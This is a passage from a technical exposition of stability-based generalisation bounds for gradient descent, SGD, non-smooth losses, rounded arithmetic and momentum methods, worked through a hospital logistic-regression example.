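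Hardt and colleagues keep the weights in a bounded region by projection. Suppose the training objective is an average nonnegative loss plus the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², and its value at w = 0 is 1. The penalty at the minimiser is then at most 1, so the minimiser lies within √(2/μ) of the origin. Projecting onto the ball of that radius only rescales weights that have left it, and the ball still contains the minimiser.

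The recursion also holds with projection, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart. Let p and q be the projections of x and y. Since p is the closest point of the set to x, moving from p towards q can't bring us closer to x, so ⟨x − p, q − p⟩ ≤ 0. Similarly, ⟨y − q, p − q⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two gives ‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨x − y, p − q⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

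When the strong convexity comes from a penalty, the bounded region matters less. A step on the penalised loss multiplies the weights by 1 − ημ and then subtracts the ordinary gradient, so the method is called weight decay. The penalty's gradient is μw whichever example the step uses, so it cancels when we compare two updates from the same point. G therefore only has to bound the gradient of the unpenalised loss, and 2G²/(μn) bounds the change in that loss. In logistic regression G = 1 everywhere, and we need the ball only to keep the loss within a range of M. But with squared error the gradient grows with the weights. The ball widens like 1/√μ as the penalty weakens, so G² grows like 1/μ and the bound on γ grows like 1/(μ²n).

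### Recently visited examples in SGD

Hardt and colleagues proved that the bound 2G²/(μn) holds on average over the seed for SGD with a constant step size. A single run can be far more sensitive, because replacing the record used at the last step can move the weights by 2ηG, and no later steps shrink that change. In one reshuffled pass over 10,000 records with G = 1 and η = μ = 0.1, replacing the last record visited can change the loss by 0.2, while the seed-averaged γ is 0.002. The root mean square of the possible change in loss, taken over all positions in the pass, is 0.014.

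The difference disappears with the shrinking steps η_t = 1/(μt), which Hardt and colleagues also analyse. A push at step t is proportional to 1/t and is multiplied by t/T by the end of training, so every visit contributes the same amount, 2G/(μT). After k reshuffled passes, each example has been visited k times in T = kn steps, and its sensitivity is 2G²/(μn) for every seed. The first β/μ steps of this schedule are too long for the contraction to hold, but we can start the count at t = β/μ. Hardt and colleagues instead keep the long steps and add a term βM/(μn) for the chance that SGD samples the replaced example during them.

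### The exact minimiser

As T grows, full-batch descent converges to the minimiser of the penalised training loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the stability of this minimiser in 2002, and a short argument gives the same result. The objective for S has zero gradient at its minimiser. The objective for S′ differs in one of its n terms, so its gradient at that point has length at most 2G/n. The gradient of a μ-strongly convex function is at least μ times as long as the distance to the minimiser, so the two minimisers are at most 2G/(μn) apart.

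Bousquet and Elisseeff write the penalty as λ‖w‖², so μ = 2λ. In our symbols, they prove that removing an example changes the loss by at most G²/(μn). Replacing an example doubles the bound to 2G²/(μn), which is the limit of the recursion. Their proof compares values of the objective instead of gradients, so it also covers losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. Unlike their theorem, the recursion applies to runs that stop early.

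The coin-flip loss Gzw shows that the bound is tight. With the penalty, gradient descent converges to w = −Gz̄/μ instead of drifting without limit. Replacing a +1 with a −1 moves this point by 2G/(μn), which changes the loss Gw by 2G²/(μn).

### How strong should the penalty be?

A stronger penalty makes training more stable but fits the data less well, which textbooks call the fitting–stability trade-off. Let w* be the best model without a penalty, at a distance r from the origin. The penalised minimiser's training loss exceeds that of w* by at most (μ/2)r². Adding the expected gap, its expected loss on new data exceeds that of w* by at most

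(μ/2)r² + 2G²/(μn)

This is smallest at μ = 2G/(r√n), where it equals 2rG/√n. For the hospital's logistic regression, with r = G = 1 and 10,000 records, the best penalty is μ = 0.02 and the bound is 0.02.

The table gives the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound on the gap, with δ = 1% and M = 1, for a fixed penalty and for one set by the formula.

| Penalty | γ, n = 10,000 | Bound on the gap, n = 10,000 | γ, n = 1 million | Bound on the gap, n = 1 million |
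|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.00002 | 0.062 |
| μ = 2/√n | 0.01 | 3.06 | 0.001 | 3.04 |

The McDiarmid bound shrinks like 1/√n when the penalty is fixed, because γ is then of order 1/n. The penalty that gives the best average guarantee makes γ of order 1/√n, and the bound is then vacuous at every sample size. A hospital with 10,000 records that chose its penalty to minimise the McDiarmid bound would take μ ≈ 0.35, about 17 times the value that gives the best average guarantee, μ ≈ 0.02. The mean-square bound with Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.42 at μ = 0.02, and the log-free bound for the gap also shrinks like 1/√n.

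### Excess risk can shrink like 1/n

Because of sampling error, no general bound on the gap can shrink faster than order 1/√n, but the excess risk R(A(S)) − R(w*) can. From here on, the loss includes any penalty, and w* minimises the population risk of that loss.

No model has lower training loss than an exact minimiser, so the minimiser's expected excess risk is at most its expected gap, which is at most 2G²/(μn). Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan proved a bound of this order in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009). Markov's inequality then gives a bound of 2G²/(μnδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. They asked whether ln(1/δ) could replace 1/δ while keeping the same rate.

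Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, answered yes, up to a factor ln n. The sampling errors of the trained model and of w* come from the same examples, so they largely cancel when the two models are close. Strong convexity keeps the models close whenever the excess risk is small. For any w,

E(ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z))² ≤ G²‖w − w*‖² ≤ (2G²/μ)·(R(w) − R(w*))

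The first inequality is the Lipschitz property, and the second holds because the risk rises by at least (μ/2)‖w − w*‖² away from its minimum. This is a case of the Bernstein condition, in which the excess risk controls the variance of the difference in loss. Write x for the excess risk and B for 2G²/μ. Apart from the stability term, Bernstein's inequality then limits x to about √(Bx·ln(1/δ)/n), plus terms of order 1/n. Solving for x gives order B·ln(1/δ)/n. The stability term, from the 2019 concentration bound, brings the factor ln n, and the total is of order

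(G²/(μn))·ln n·ln(1/δ)

For smooth losses, gradient descent with η = 1/β needs about (β/μ)·ln n steps to reach this rate, because the remaining training loss falls geometrically while γ stays below 2G²/(μn) throughout.

In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor ln n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every exact minimiser of the training loss has an excess risk of at most

1310·G²·ln(e²/δ)/(μn)

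The new bound has a large constant. At δ = 1% it is about 8,650·G²/(μn), compared with 200·G²/(μn) from Markov's inequality, and it is tighter only when δ is below about 1 in 7,000. Its rate in n still gives a useful guarantee for weight decay. With μ of order 1/√n, both the excess risk and the loss added by the penalty shrink like 1/√n with high probability.

The 1/n rate can't be improved in general. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen take the loss (w − z)²/2, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical minimiser is the sample mean z̄, and its excess risk is z̄²/2, which averages 1/(2n). With probability at least 1/12, the excess risk is at least 1/(4n).

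### Many minimisers: the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Strong convexity allows only one minimiser. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker and requires that, at every w, the training loss exceeds its minimum by at most ‖∇R_S(w)‖²/(2μ). Every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, but the loss needn't be convex and may have many minimisers. With two weights, for example, the loss w_1²/2 satisfies the condition with μ = 1, and its minimisers form a line.

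Stability can fail in such a valley, because two runs on neighbouring samples may stop at distant points. Zhu, Li, Yi and Liu claimed in 2025 that the gradients at the two minimisers differ by at most order 1/n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen disprove this with a three-weight example, where the claimed limit is 100/n but the actual difference is 2 − 1/n. The excess risk in this example still falls like 1/n² on average, so a model can generalise well without being stable.

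Their own result therefore doesn't assume that the chosen minimiser is stable. Suppose the losses are nonnegative and β-smooth on the whole space, the PL condition holds for almost every sample, no example's gradient at w* is longer than G, and n ≥ 4β/μ. Let v be the variance of the gradient at w*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every minimiser of the training loss has an excess risk of at most

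14βv·ln(6/δ)/(μ²n) + 10βG²·ln²(6/δ)/(μ²n²)

The proof uses concentration only at w*, which doesn't depend on the sample. The training gradient there is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it is small, and by the PL condition some training minimiser is then close to w*. The proof then compares the population risks of the training minimisers. For gradient descent with step size 1/β, the excess risk is at most twice this bound plus a term that is multiplied by 1 − μ/β at each step. If v is of order 1/n, so that w* fits nearly every example, the excess risk is of order 1/n².

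For the loss (w − z)²/2 with 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.009, while the true excess risk stays below about 0.0003 in 99% of samples. The assumptions are also demanding, since the training loss must be strongly convex with the same μ for almost every possible sample. Least squares without a penalty does not meet this requirement if the directions of the examples vary continuously, because a sample may by chance contain only nearly parallel examples, which makes its training loss almost flat in some direction.

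Another counterexample to the 2025 paper depends on a boundary. Each example is one of 2n equally likely categories, and the loss on category j is 1 − u + (1 − v_j)²/4, with u ≤ 1. A model with u = 1, v_j = 1 for the categories in the sample and v_j = −1 for the others has zero training loss, but its population risk is at least 1/2. The usual PL condition holds only because the slope in u is −1 everywhere, even at the boundary, where u can't increase any further. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's version for bounded regions discounts the part of the gradient that points out of the region.

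## Non-smooth losses and rounded arithmetic: updates that push two runs apart

Most of the stability bounds so far rely on the fact that, for a convex β-smooth loss, a gradient step of size at most 2/β on the same data never moves two runs farther apart. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this. If the loss has a kink, or the computer rounds every update to a grid, the same update can send two nearly identical runs in different directions. The distance between them can then grow far beyond what the replaced example contributes directly.

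### One step across a kink

The hinge loss of support vector machines is max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), where y is the label and y⟨w, x⟩ is the margin. The loss is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. It has no gradient where the margin is exactly 1, so the algorithm uses a subgradient there, which is the slope of any plane that touches the loss at that point and never rises above it.

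Suppose a record has y = 1 and an x of length 1, and the weights of two runs differ only along x, with ⟨w, x⟩ equal to 0.9999 in the first run and 1.0001 in the second. Under the hinge loss, a gradient step of size 0.01 on this record raises ⟨w, x⟩ to 1.0099 in the first run and leaves the second unchanged. The distance between the weights grows from 0.0002 to 0.0098, although both runs used the same record.

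If such jumps could all point the same way, the distance would grow like ηGT at any sample size, and stability would give no guarantee. Convexity rules that out. Suppose g_v and g_w are subgradients of a convex function f at v and w. Then f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨g_w, v − w⟩ and f(w) ≥ f(v) + ⟨g_v, w − v⟩, and adding the two gives

⟨g_v − g_w, v − w⟩ ≥ 0

Monotonicity means that a step on shared data can push two runs towards each other, past each other or sideways, but not directly apart.

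### A recursion for the squared distance

Let g_t and g_t′ be the subgradients that two full-batch runs on neighbouring samples use at step t. Expanding the square gives

D²_{t+1} ≤ D²_t − 2η⟨g_t − g_t′, w_t − w_t′⟩ + η²‖g_t − g_t′‖²

and projecting onto a convex set afterwards can only shrink the left side. No subgradient is longer than G, so the last term is at most 4η²G². For the inner product, we split g_t − g_t′ as in the smooth case. One part compares subgradients of the same training loss at the two points, and by monotonicity it can't increase the distance. The other part compares the two training losses at the same point, where they differ in one example out of n, so its length is at most 2G/n. Together,

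D²_{t+1} ≤ D²_t + 4η²G² + 4ηG·D_t/n

Let D be the largest distance the runs reach in T steps. Summing the recursion gives D² ≤ 4η²G²T + (4ηGT/n)·D, and solving this quadratic inequality gives

D_T ≤ 2ηG√T + 4ηGT/n

Multiplying by G gives γ ≤ 2G²η√T + 4G²ηT/n. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues proved this bound and versions for SGD in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020). If a fixed seed visits the replaced example N_i times, the same recursion gives D_T ≤ 2ηG√T + 4ηG·N_i.

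The term proportional to ηT/n is the smooth bound with its constant doubled. The term proportional to η√T is new and doesn't depend on n. A larger sample weakens the push from the replaced example, but once that push has separated the runs, kinks in the shared losses can widen the separation at every step. In the worst case, the pushes from the kinks are perpendicular to the current difference between the runs, so the squares of their lengths add, which gives √T instead of T.

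### Many small steps instead of a few large ones

On a smooth convex loss, only the total step length ηT matters for stability. With kinks, it also matters how many steps make up that length. Suppose the hospital switches from logistic regression to the hinge loss and projects onto a ball of radius 2, so that a margin of 1 is within reach. The loss then lies between 0 and 3. With G = 1 and 10,000 records, these three schedules all have ηT = 100:

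| Steps T | Step size η | Bound on γ, smooth loss | Bound on γ, loss with kinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (= n) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.04 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 100 million (= n²) | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The usual choice for a single pass of SGD is T = n and η = 1/√n. The term 2G²η√T then equals 2G² at every sample size, so there is no useful stability. With T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), both terms are of order 1/√n and γ is at most 6G²/√n. The average of the weights over the run then has a training loss within about 0.02 of the minimum, so the hospital's expected loss on new patients is within 0.08 of the lowest expected loss in the ball.

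Bassily and colleagues show that varying the step size, for example by shrinking it over time, can't reduce the order of the number of steps needed, at least by this argument. For varying steps, √(Σ η_t²) replaces η√T and must be of order 1/√n for stability. The training loss comes within order 1/√n of its minimum only if Σ η_t is at least of order √n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ η_t is at most √T·√(Σ η_t²), so T must be at least of order n².

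For the hospital, n² steps of SGD take 10,000 passes over the records, and n² steps of full-batch descent take 10,000 times as much computation as that. The classical argument for SGD, which relies on every example being fresh, gives the same rate after one pass.

The full-batch bound on D_T holds for every pair of neighbouring samples, so the concentration results from earlier sections apply. With T = n² and γ = 6/√n, the stability term from McDiarmid's inequality is about 18 at every sample size. Combining the mean-square bound with Chebyshev's inequality limits the gap to 2.4 with 99% confidence at n = 10,000. This bound is barely informative for a loss with a range of 3, but it shrinks like 1/√n.

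### A loss that reaches the bound

No better proof could remove the η√T term for convex losses in general. Bassily and colleagues show this with a model that has at least T weights, all starting at zero, and a step size of at most 1/√T. The ordinary examples all have the loss

max(0, w_1 − ν, …, w_T − ν)

for some tiny ν. If the sample contains only these, every w_i − ν is negative, the subgradient is zero, and the run never moves. Now replace one example by one with the loss −(w_1 + … + w_T)/K, where K is enormous. The first step raises all the weights by a minute amount, just enough to pass ν. From then on, each step finds a weight that is still above ν and lowers that weight alone by about η. After T steps nearly every weight has dropped by η, and the run is a distance of about η√T from where it started.

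The replaced example can cause the two runs to start separating even when its gradient is arbitrarily small, whereas with a smooth loss, an example with a tiny gradient has a tiny effect.

For full-batch descent in a ball of radius 1, this construction gives a lower bound of order min{1, η√T + ηT/n} on the distance between the two runs. For SGD with replacement or with a fixed order of examples, the lower bound is of order min{1, T/n}·η√T + ηT/n, averaged over the seed. The factor min{1, T/n} appears because a run shorter than one pass may never visit the replaced example. The η√T term requires at least min{T, 1/η²} weights and a run that starts exactly at the kink. Bassily and colleagues note that random initial weights would spoil the construction.

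### Whether the instability causes overfitting

An unstable algorithm need not overfit. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) point out in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* that the two runs in the example above end far apart, but both end at weights that do well on new data. So they built an example in which full-batch gradient descent does overfit.

Each training example is a long string of random bits, one for each weight. A 1 means that the example penalises its weight for moving away from zero. With more than 2^n weights, some have a 0 in all n examples, so the training loss doesn't penalise them for moving. A tiny linear term in the loss raises exactly these weights above zero, and the kinked function from the previous example then pushes them down one at a time, each by η. After T steps, about T of them have moved. A new example penalises about half of those,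 so the loss on new data is of order η√T, while the training loss stays close to its minimum. With T = n and η = 1/√n, η√T is 1, so the loss on new data doesn't shrink as the sample size grows.

A model with 2^n weights is not realistic. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the requirement to a number of weights d proportional to n. For T up to order d³, some convex problem makes the excess risk of full-batch descent at least a constant times

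min{d/n, 1}·min{η√T, 1}

With η = 1/√T this is of order d/n, the worst possible order for any method that finds a near-minimiser of the training loss. On such problems, gradient descent with the standard step size has no advantage over picking a minimiser at random or even adversarially. The proved constant is only about 1/144,000,000, so the theorem establishes how the excess risk scales but not that it is large enough to notice in practice.

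SGD does better, but only for one pass. With η = 1/√n, its excess risk after one pass is of order 1/√n. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that a second pass with the same step size can raise this to a constant. From the end of the second pass, and for up to n passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T. The paper constructs a loss for which small changes in the weights record which examples the run has visited. The gradients can then steer the run towards weights that fit the whole sample and nothing else, but only after a full pass, because until then the weights hold no information about the examples still to come. When SGD samples with replacement, the same happens after about n·ln n steps, by which time it has probably visited every example.

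With η = 1/√n, the generalisation gap can be of constant size even after one pass. This gap is in the harmless direction, since the model does worse on its training data than on new data. The stability bound for a single pass is therefore not a loose estimate of the gap, but the size of the gap does not indicate how well the model has learned.

A penalty on large weights doesn't solve the problem either. With weight decay of strength μ, each step multiplies the existing separation by 1 − ημ, while kinks can still add up to 4η²G² to its square. The two effects balance at a distance of about G·√(2η/μ), plus a term of order G/(μn). For G = 1, μ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, this is 3.2, against 0.01 for a smooth loss with 10,000 records. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a step size of 0.000001, and the run then needs about 50 million steps, or n²/2, for the effect of its starting point to fade. Bousquet and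 Elisseeff showed that the exact minimiser of the penalised training loss is stable with or without kinks, so the instability comes from stopping short of it. Amir and colleagues prove that even with a penalty and the standard shrinking steps, full-batch descent needs order n² steps in the worst case to come within order 1/√n of the best population risk.

For the hinge loss itself the outlook is much better. It belongs to the class of linear predictors, in which the loss on an example depends on the weights only through the single number ⟨w, x⟩. The kinked functions in the constructions above compare many weights at once and fall outside this class. For linear predictors with inputs of length at most 1, as Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, recall, the largest gap over all weights in a ball of radius B is at most 2GB/√n on average. This largest gap is itself a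 function of the sample, and replacing one example changes it by at most M/n, whatever the training method does. McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) − R_S(w) ≤ 2GB/√n + M·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for every w in the ball

With B = 2, M = 3 and 10,000 records, the hospital's bound is 0.086 at 99% confidence, for any step size and any number of steps. The same argument gives 0.035 for the logistic regression of the earlier sections, where the best stability bound at ηT = 100 was 0.81. For linear models in a ball, a bound over all weights works better, and stability is more useful for losses where no such bound exists.

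The 2022 paper also drops the projection. Without it the weights could move far from the origin, and a bound over a ball large enough to contain them would be weak. But with high probability every run stays within about ηGT/√n + ηG√T, up to logarithms, of one fixed path that depends only on the data distribution, so the argument needs only a ball of that radius around the path. The radius enters the gap multiplied by G/√n, so the term η√T that ruined stability becomes η√T/√n. With T = n and η of order 1/√n, full-batch descent then learns at nearly the best possible rate, with no penalty or projection.

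The upper bounds on excess risk also contain the term ηT/n, and no lower bound matches it. Amir and colleagues prove only that full-batch descent can fail when ηT exceeds about 2^(2n). Livni asks whether a run with a small η√T but a large ηT/n, which is unstable by every known bound, might still learn. This question is open, including for smooth losses.

### Weights on a grid

Rounding can separate two runs even when the loss is linear. Shin and Park also apply their grid with spacing Δ to full-batch descent, rounding each update η∇R_S(w) to the nearest multiple of Δ, with ties going to the even multiple. Suppose each example z is either 0 or 1, the model has one weight w that starts at 0, and the loss is −zGw. If k of the n examples are ones, the gradient of the training loss is −Gk/n everywhere, so each step raises the weight by ηGk/n, rounded to the grid.

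Let n = 10,000, G = 1 and η = Δ = 0.001. A sample with 5,000 ones gives an update of 0.0005, which is half a grid step and rounds to 0, so the weight never moves. A sample with 5,001 ones gives an update of 0.0005001, which rounds up to 0.001. After 1,000 steps, the first run is at 0 and the second is at 1. In exact arithmetic, they would be 0.0001 apart.

Each run behaves the same way at every step, so the separation grows by one grid step each time and reaches ΔT. The losses at z = 1 then differ by GΔT, which doesn't depend on n. Shin and Park use this argument to prove that whenever ηG > Δ/2, the uniform stability of full-batch descent with rounding to the nearest grid point is at least of order GΔT. In the example, γ is 1, the full range of the loss, so every bound that uses γ is vacuous.

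Yet the model generalises. If a fraction p of the population are ones, the gap is

R(w_T) − R_S(w_T) = G·w_T·(k/n − p)

With p = 1/2, the weight ends at 0 or 1, and k/n is typically within 0.005 of p. The gap averages 0.002 and is below about 0.012 in 99% of samples.

The swapping identity gives the same average. Swapping one example changes the trained weight only if the other 9,999 contain exactly 5,000 ones, which has a probability of about 0.8%. The swap must also exchange a 0 and a 1 in the order that counts towards the gap, which has a probability of 1/4. Multiplying these by the change in loss of 1 gives 0.002. Uniform stability is a worst case over samples, so it depends only on these rare ones and overstates the average effect of a swap. Although a swap rarely changes the weight, the weight doesn't concentrate, and is close to a coin flip between 0 and 1.

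Shin and Park prove an upper bound for any G-Lipschitz loss, provided there are only two possible examples. Rounding at most doubles the length of an update, so the weights move at most 2ηGT in total, and the losses on the two examples together change by at most 4ηG²T. The fraction of ones in the sample differs from p by at most 1/(2√n) on average. The expected gap is therefore at most

2ηG²T/√n

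They also show that a gap of order GΔT/√n does occur. In exact arithmetic the gap is of order T/n, so rounding makes generalisation worse, though far less than the stability analysis suggests. In the example above, the average gap without rounding would be 0.000025, one-eightieth of the gap with rounding. The proof depends heavily on there being only two possible examples, because a single number, k/n, then describes the whole sample. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for richer data, and the construction of Amir and colleagues is a reason not to assume one holds.

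Rounding also limits the use of small steps to handle kinks. If ηG is below Δ/2, every update rounds to zero and the weights never change. The schedule with T = n² needs η = 0.000001 for 10,000 records, so with G = 1 the weights would stay fixed if the grid spacing Δ were above 0.000002.

### Rounded SGD

SGD avoids the tipping problem because the replaced example has no effect until SGD samples it. With one weight, the rounded step is still non-expansive, the property that earlier gave a stability constant of order T/n.

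With two or more weights, rounding each weight separately can push runs apart even on a smooth convex loss. Shin and Park construct a loss for the ordinary examples whose gradient at the origin rounds to zero. Once the second weight drops by one grid step, the gradient in the first weight is slightly above Δ/2 and rounds up to Δ. A run on only ordinary examples stays at the origin. A run with one replaced example also stays there until it draws that example, which lowers the second weight. After that, the first weight moves by Δ in nearly every step.

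Over T ≤ n steps, the run draws the replaced example with probability of order T/n, and the two runs then drift apart by a distance of order ΔT. The stability constant is therefore of order T²/n, and a matching upper bound holds. Kinks in the loss push the runs at right angles to their existing separation, so the distance grows only as √T, whereas rounding errors can all point the same way and make it grow as T.

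### Random rounding

Another option is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average update exact. An update of 0.3Δ then becomes Δ with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. Full-batch runs no longer cross a rounding threshold together. If two runs use the same random numbers, a small difference between their updates makes them round differently only with probability proportional to that difference. For fixed Δ, the distance between the runs goes to zero as n grows. Random rounding also keeps the weights from freezing when updates are tiny, because those updates don't always round to zero.

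The drawback is a dependence on the number of weights d. Suppose two runs are 0.0002 apart, with the difference spread evenly over a million weights, and Δ = 0.001. Each weight differs by 0.0000002 and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of rounding differently. About 200 weights round differently, each by 0.001, so the distance grows about 70-fold, to 0.001·√200, or about 0.014. Shin and Park use this effect to construct a smooth convex loss for which the expected gap after a single step is of order d^(1/4)/n on a coarse enough grid. The known bounds on the gap don't depend on d in exact arithmetic or with rounding to the nearest grid point.

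The table shows how each bound on the distance between the runs, or on the stability constant, grows with T, n and d when η, G and Δ are fixed and T is at most n. The loss is convex and smooth throughout.

| Method | Rounding | Order of the bound | Known to be tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch | None | T/n | Yes |
| Full-batch | Nearest | T | Yes |
| SGD, one weight | Nearest | T/n | Yes |
| SGD, two or more weights | Nearest | T²/n | Yes |
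| Full-batch | Random | T/n + min{1, √d·T/n}·d^(1/4)·√T | Not in general |
| SGD | Random | d^(1/4)·T^(3/2)/n | Not in general |

When the loss is a sum of functions that each depend on one weight, random rounding no longer pushes runs apart on average. The bounds improve to order T/n + d^(1/4)·√(T/n) for full-batch descent and d^(1/4)·T/n for SGD. Shin and Park show that these bounds are tight for suitable grid spacings. The SGD bound has a better dependence on n, while the full-batch bound has a better dependence on T.

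These results apply to training that stores only the rounded weights and computes every gradient exactly. In practice, low-precision training often keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, applies the updates to that copy and rounds only when it computes the model's output. The spacing between floating-point numbers also grows with their size. Shin and Park expect their analysis to hold for floating-point weights that stay within a range where the spacing is constant, and leave the general case to future work.

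## Momentum and Nesterov acceleration

Kinks and rounding push two runs apart by making updates very sensitive to small differences. Momentum can also push them apart, even on a smooth convex loss in exact arithmetic, because each step depends on the previous step as well as the current weights.

The heavy-ball method, which Polyak introduced in 1964, adds a fraction θ of the last movement to an ordinary gradient step:

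w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇R_S(w_t) + θ(w_t − w_{t−1})

The difference w_t − w_{t−1} is the velocity, and θ lies between 0 and 1 (0.9 is a common choice). Nesterov's method, from 1983, first moves ahead along the velocity and takes the gradient there:

v_t = w_t + θ_t(w_t − w_{t−1})

w_{t+1} = v_t − η∇R_S(v_t)

Classical Nesterov acceleration uses the momentum coefficient θ_t = (t − 1)/(t + 2), which increases towards 1. On smooth convex losses, the training loss approaches its minimum at a rate of order 1/(ηT²), compared with 1/(ηT) for plain gradient descent.

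### One gradient, many steps

Suppose that a single gradient in a heavy-ball run changes by g. The weights move by −ηg at once. The next step repeats a fraction θ of that movement, the one after it θ², and so on, so if no other gradient reacts, the total movement is

ηg(1 + θ + θ² + …) = ηg/(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.9, the gradient eventually gets ten times the weight it has without momentum. The multiple is 1.9 after two steps, 5.2 after seven and 9 after 22.

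A linear loss has no curvature, so no other gradient reacts. In full-batch training on neighbouring samples, the replaced example can change the gradient by 2G/n at every step, and the heavy-ball runs end up this far apart:

D_T = (2ηG/n)·[T + (T − 1)θ + (T − 2)θ² + … + θ^(T−1)]

The bracket is at most T/(1 − θ). Under Nesterov's schedule the corresponding number is (T² + 5T + 2)/8. A gradient at step 100 of a long run eventually has a weight of about 50, because by then a gradient's contribution to later steps decays very slowly. The table gives the distance between the runs in units of 2ηG/n.

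| Steps T | Plain descent | Heavy ball, θ = 0.9 | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 41 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 910 | 1,313 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,910 | 125,625 |

Ramezani-Kebrya, Khisti and Liang (2021), in *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, used a linear loss to show that γ for stochastic heavy ball, averaged over the seed, can grow with T/n and with θ. They concluded that stability can't guarantee generalisation over many passes with momentum. But on this loss plain SGD with step size η/(1 − θ) is at least as unstable, so the example mostly shows that momentum lengthens the steps. They proposed using momentum only early in training and then setting θ to zero. In their experiments this gave a lower test error than plain SGD or momentum throughout.

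### Why one distance is not enough

For plain descent we only had to follow D_t. With momentum, two runs can have the same weights and still separate, because their velocities differ. Take a single weight, a loss with curvature a, ηa = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. If Δ_t is the signed difference between two heavy-ball runs on the same data, then

Δ_{t+1} = (1 − ηa + θ)Δ_t − θΔ_{t−1} = 1.8Δ_t − 0.9Δ_{t−1}

If the runs have the same weights but their velocities differ by 1, their weights differ by 0.9 one step later. If they have the same velocity but their weights differ by 1, their velocities differ by 0.1 one step later. The update is therefore non-expansive in neither the weights nor the velocity. Yet both runs converge to the minimum, and the difference between them oscillates inside an envelope that shrinks by about 5% a step. If a disturbance moves one run by 1, the difference grows from 1 to 1.8,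 2.34 and 2.59, then falls to 2.56 and changes sign at the tenth value.

So the state has to be a pair, either weights and velocity or, equivalently, the last two differences. For Nesterov's method with one weight,

Δ_{t+1} = A_t·[(1 + θ_t)Δ_t − θ_tΔ_{t−1}], where A_t = 1 − ηa_t

and a_t is the curvature between the two look-ahead points at step t. This is a 2×2 matrix acting on the pair (Δ_t, Δ_{t−1}), with rows ((1 + θ_t)A_t, −θ_tA_t) and (1, 0). To bound the distance after T steps, we have to bound a product of T such matrices.

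On a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, so A_t never changes. In that case the product grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and adding up the effects of the replaced example at every step gives the 2018 bounds of Chen and colleagues. For full-batch heavy ball with η below (1 − θ)/β,

γ ≤ 4G²ηT/((1 − √θ)n)

and for Nesterov's method with η ≤ 1/β,

γ ≤ 4G²ηT²/n

The linear loss comes within a factor of about 4 of the first bound in long runs and 16 of the second, so both bounds have the right order.

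On a quadratic problem with G = β = η = 1, 10,000 examples and a minimiser at distance 1 from the start, Nesterov acceleration saves computation but doesn't improve the statistical guarantee. After T steps, its remaining training loss is at most 2/T², so the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most 4T²/n + 2/T². This bound is smallest after eight steps, at about 0.057. Plain descent has a better guarantee of 0.04, but needs 100 steps to reach it.

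A different accelerated method could not be much more stable, because Chen and colleagues proved that any method converging like 1/T² has a worst-case γ of at least order T²/n. They conjectured that their two upper bounds hold for all smooth convex losses, which would have made Nesterov's method as stable as its convergence rate allows.

### Exponential separation

Attia and Koren (2021) disproved the conjecture for Nesterov's method in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, showing that the stability constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

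The trouble comes from curvature that changes between steps. Suppose θ = 0.9 and two runs repeat a pattern of one step where the curvature is 1/η and two steps where the loss is linear. Just before the curved step, one run is ahead by 1. The curved step removes this lead, since A_t = 0. But the trailing run moved farther during that step, so it now has the greater velocity. It pulls ahead by 0.9 after one linear step and by 1.71 after two. The next curved step reverses the roles again. The lead is multiplied by 1.71 every three steps, and by about 46,000 in 60 steps. With plain descent on the same pattern, the first curved step would remove the lead permanently.

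A sequence of curvatures is a valid example only if some convex function produces it. Attia and Koren build such a function of one weight. They start with the linear loss −Gw and run the method from two points a distance ε apart. With η = 1/β, they wait 30 steps and then put curvature β on the interval between the two look-ahead points, leaving the loss linear elsewhere. Both runs move only to the right, and by then their steps are so long that neither lands in the interval at any other step. The curvature therefore acts only once, and it leaves the trailing run moving faster than the leading one. Ten steps later they add another curved interval in the same way, wider than the first, and so on.

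The distance between the runs at least triples from one bend to the next. Each bend reduces the steepness of the slope by β times the bend's width, but the early bends are so narrow that the slope stays steeper than G/2 until the runs are about G/(3β) apart. A final curved piece levels the function off so that it has a minimum. The resulting function is convex, β-smooth and G-Lipschitz.

To get from different starting points to neighbouring samples, they choose a replaced example whose loss nudges one run ahead by about βη²G/n in the first step and is flat from then on. Nearly all the other examples carry the function with the bends. At the steps where the bends sit,

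γ ≥ min{G²/(3β), c·(βη²G²/n)·exp(c′ηβT)}

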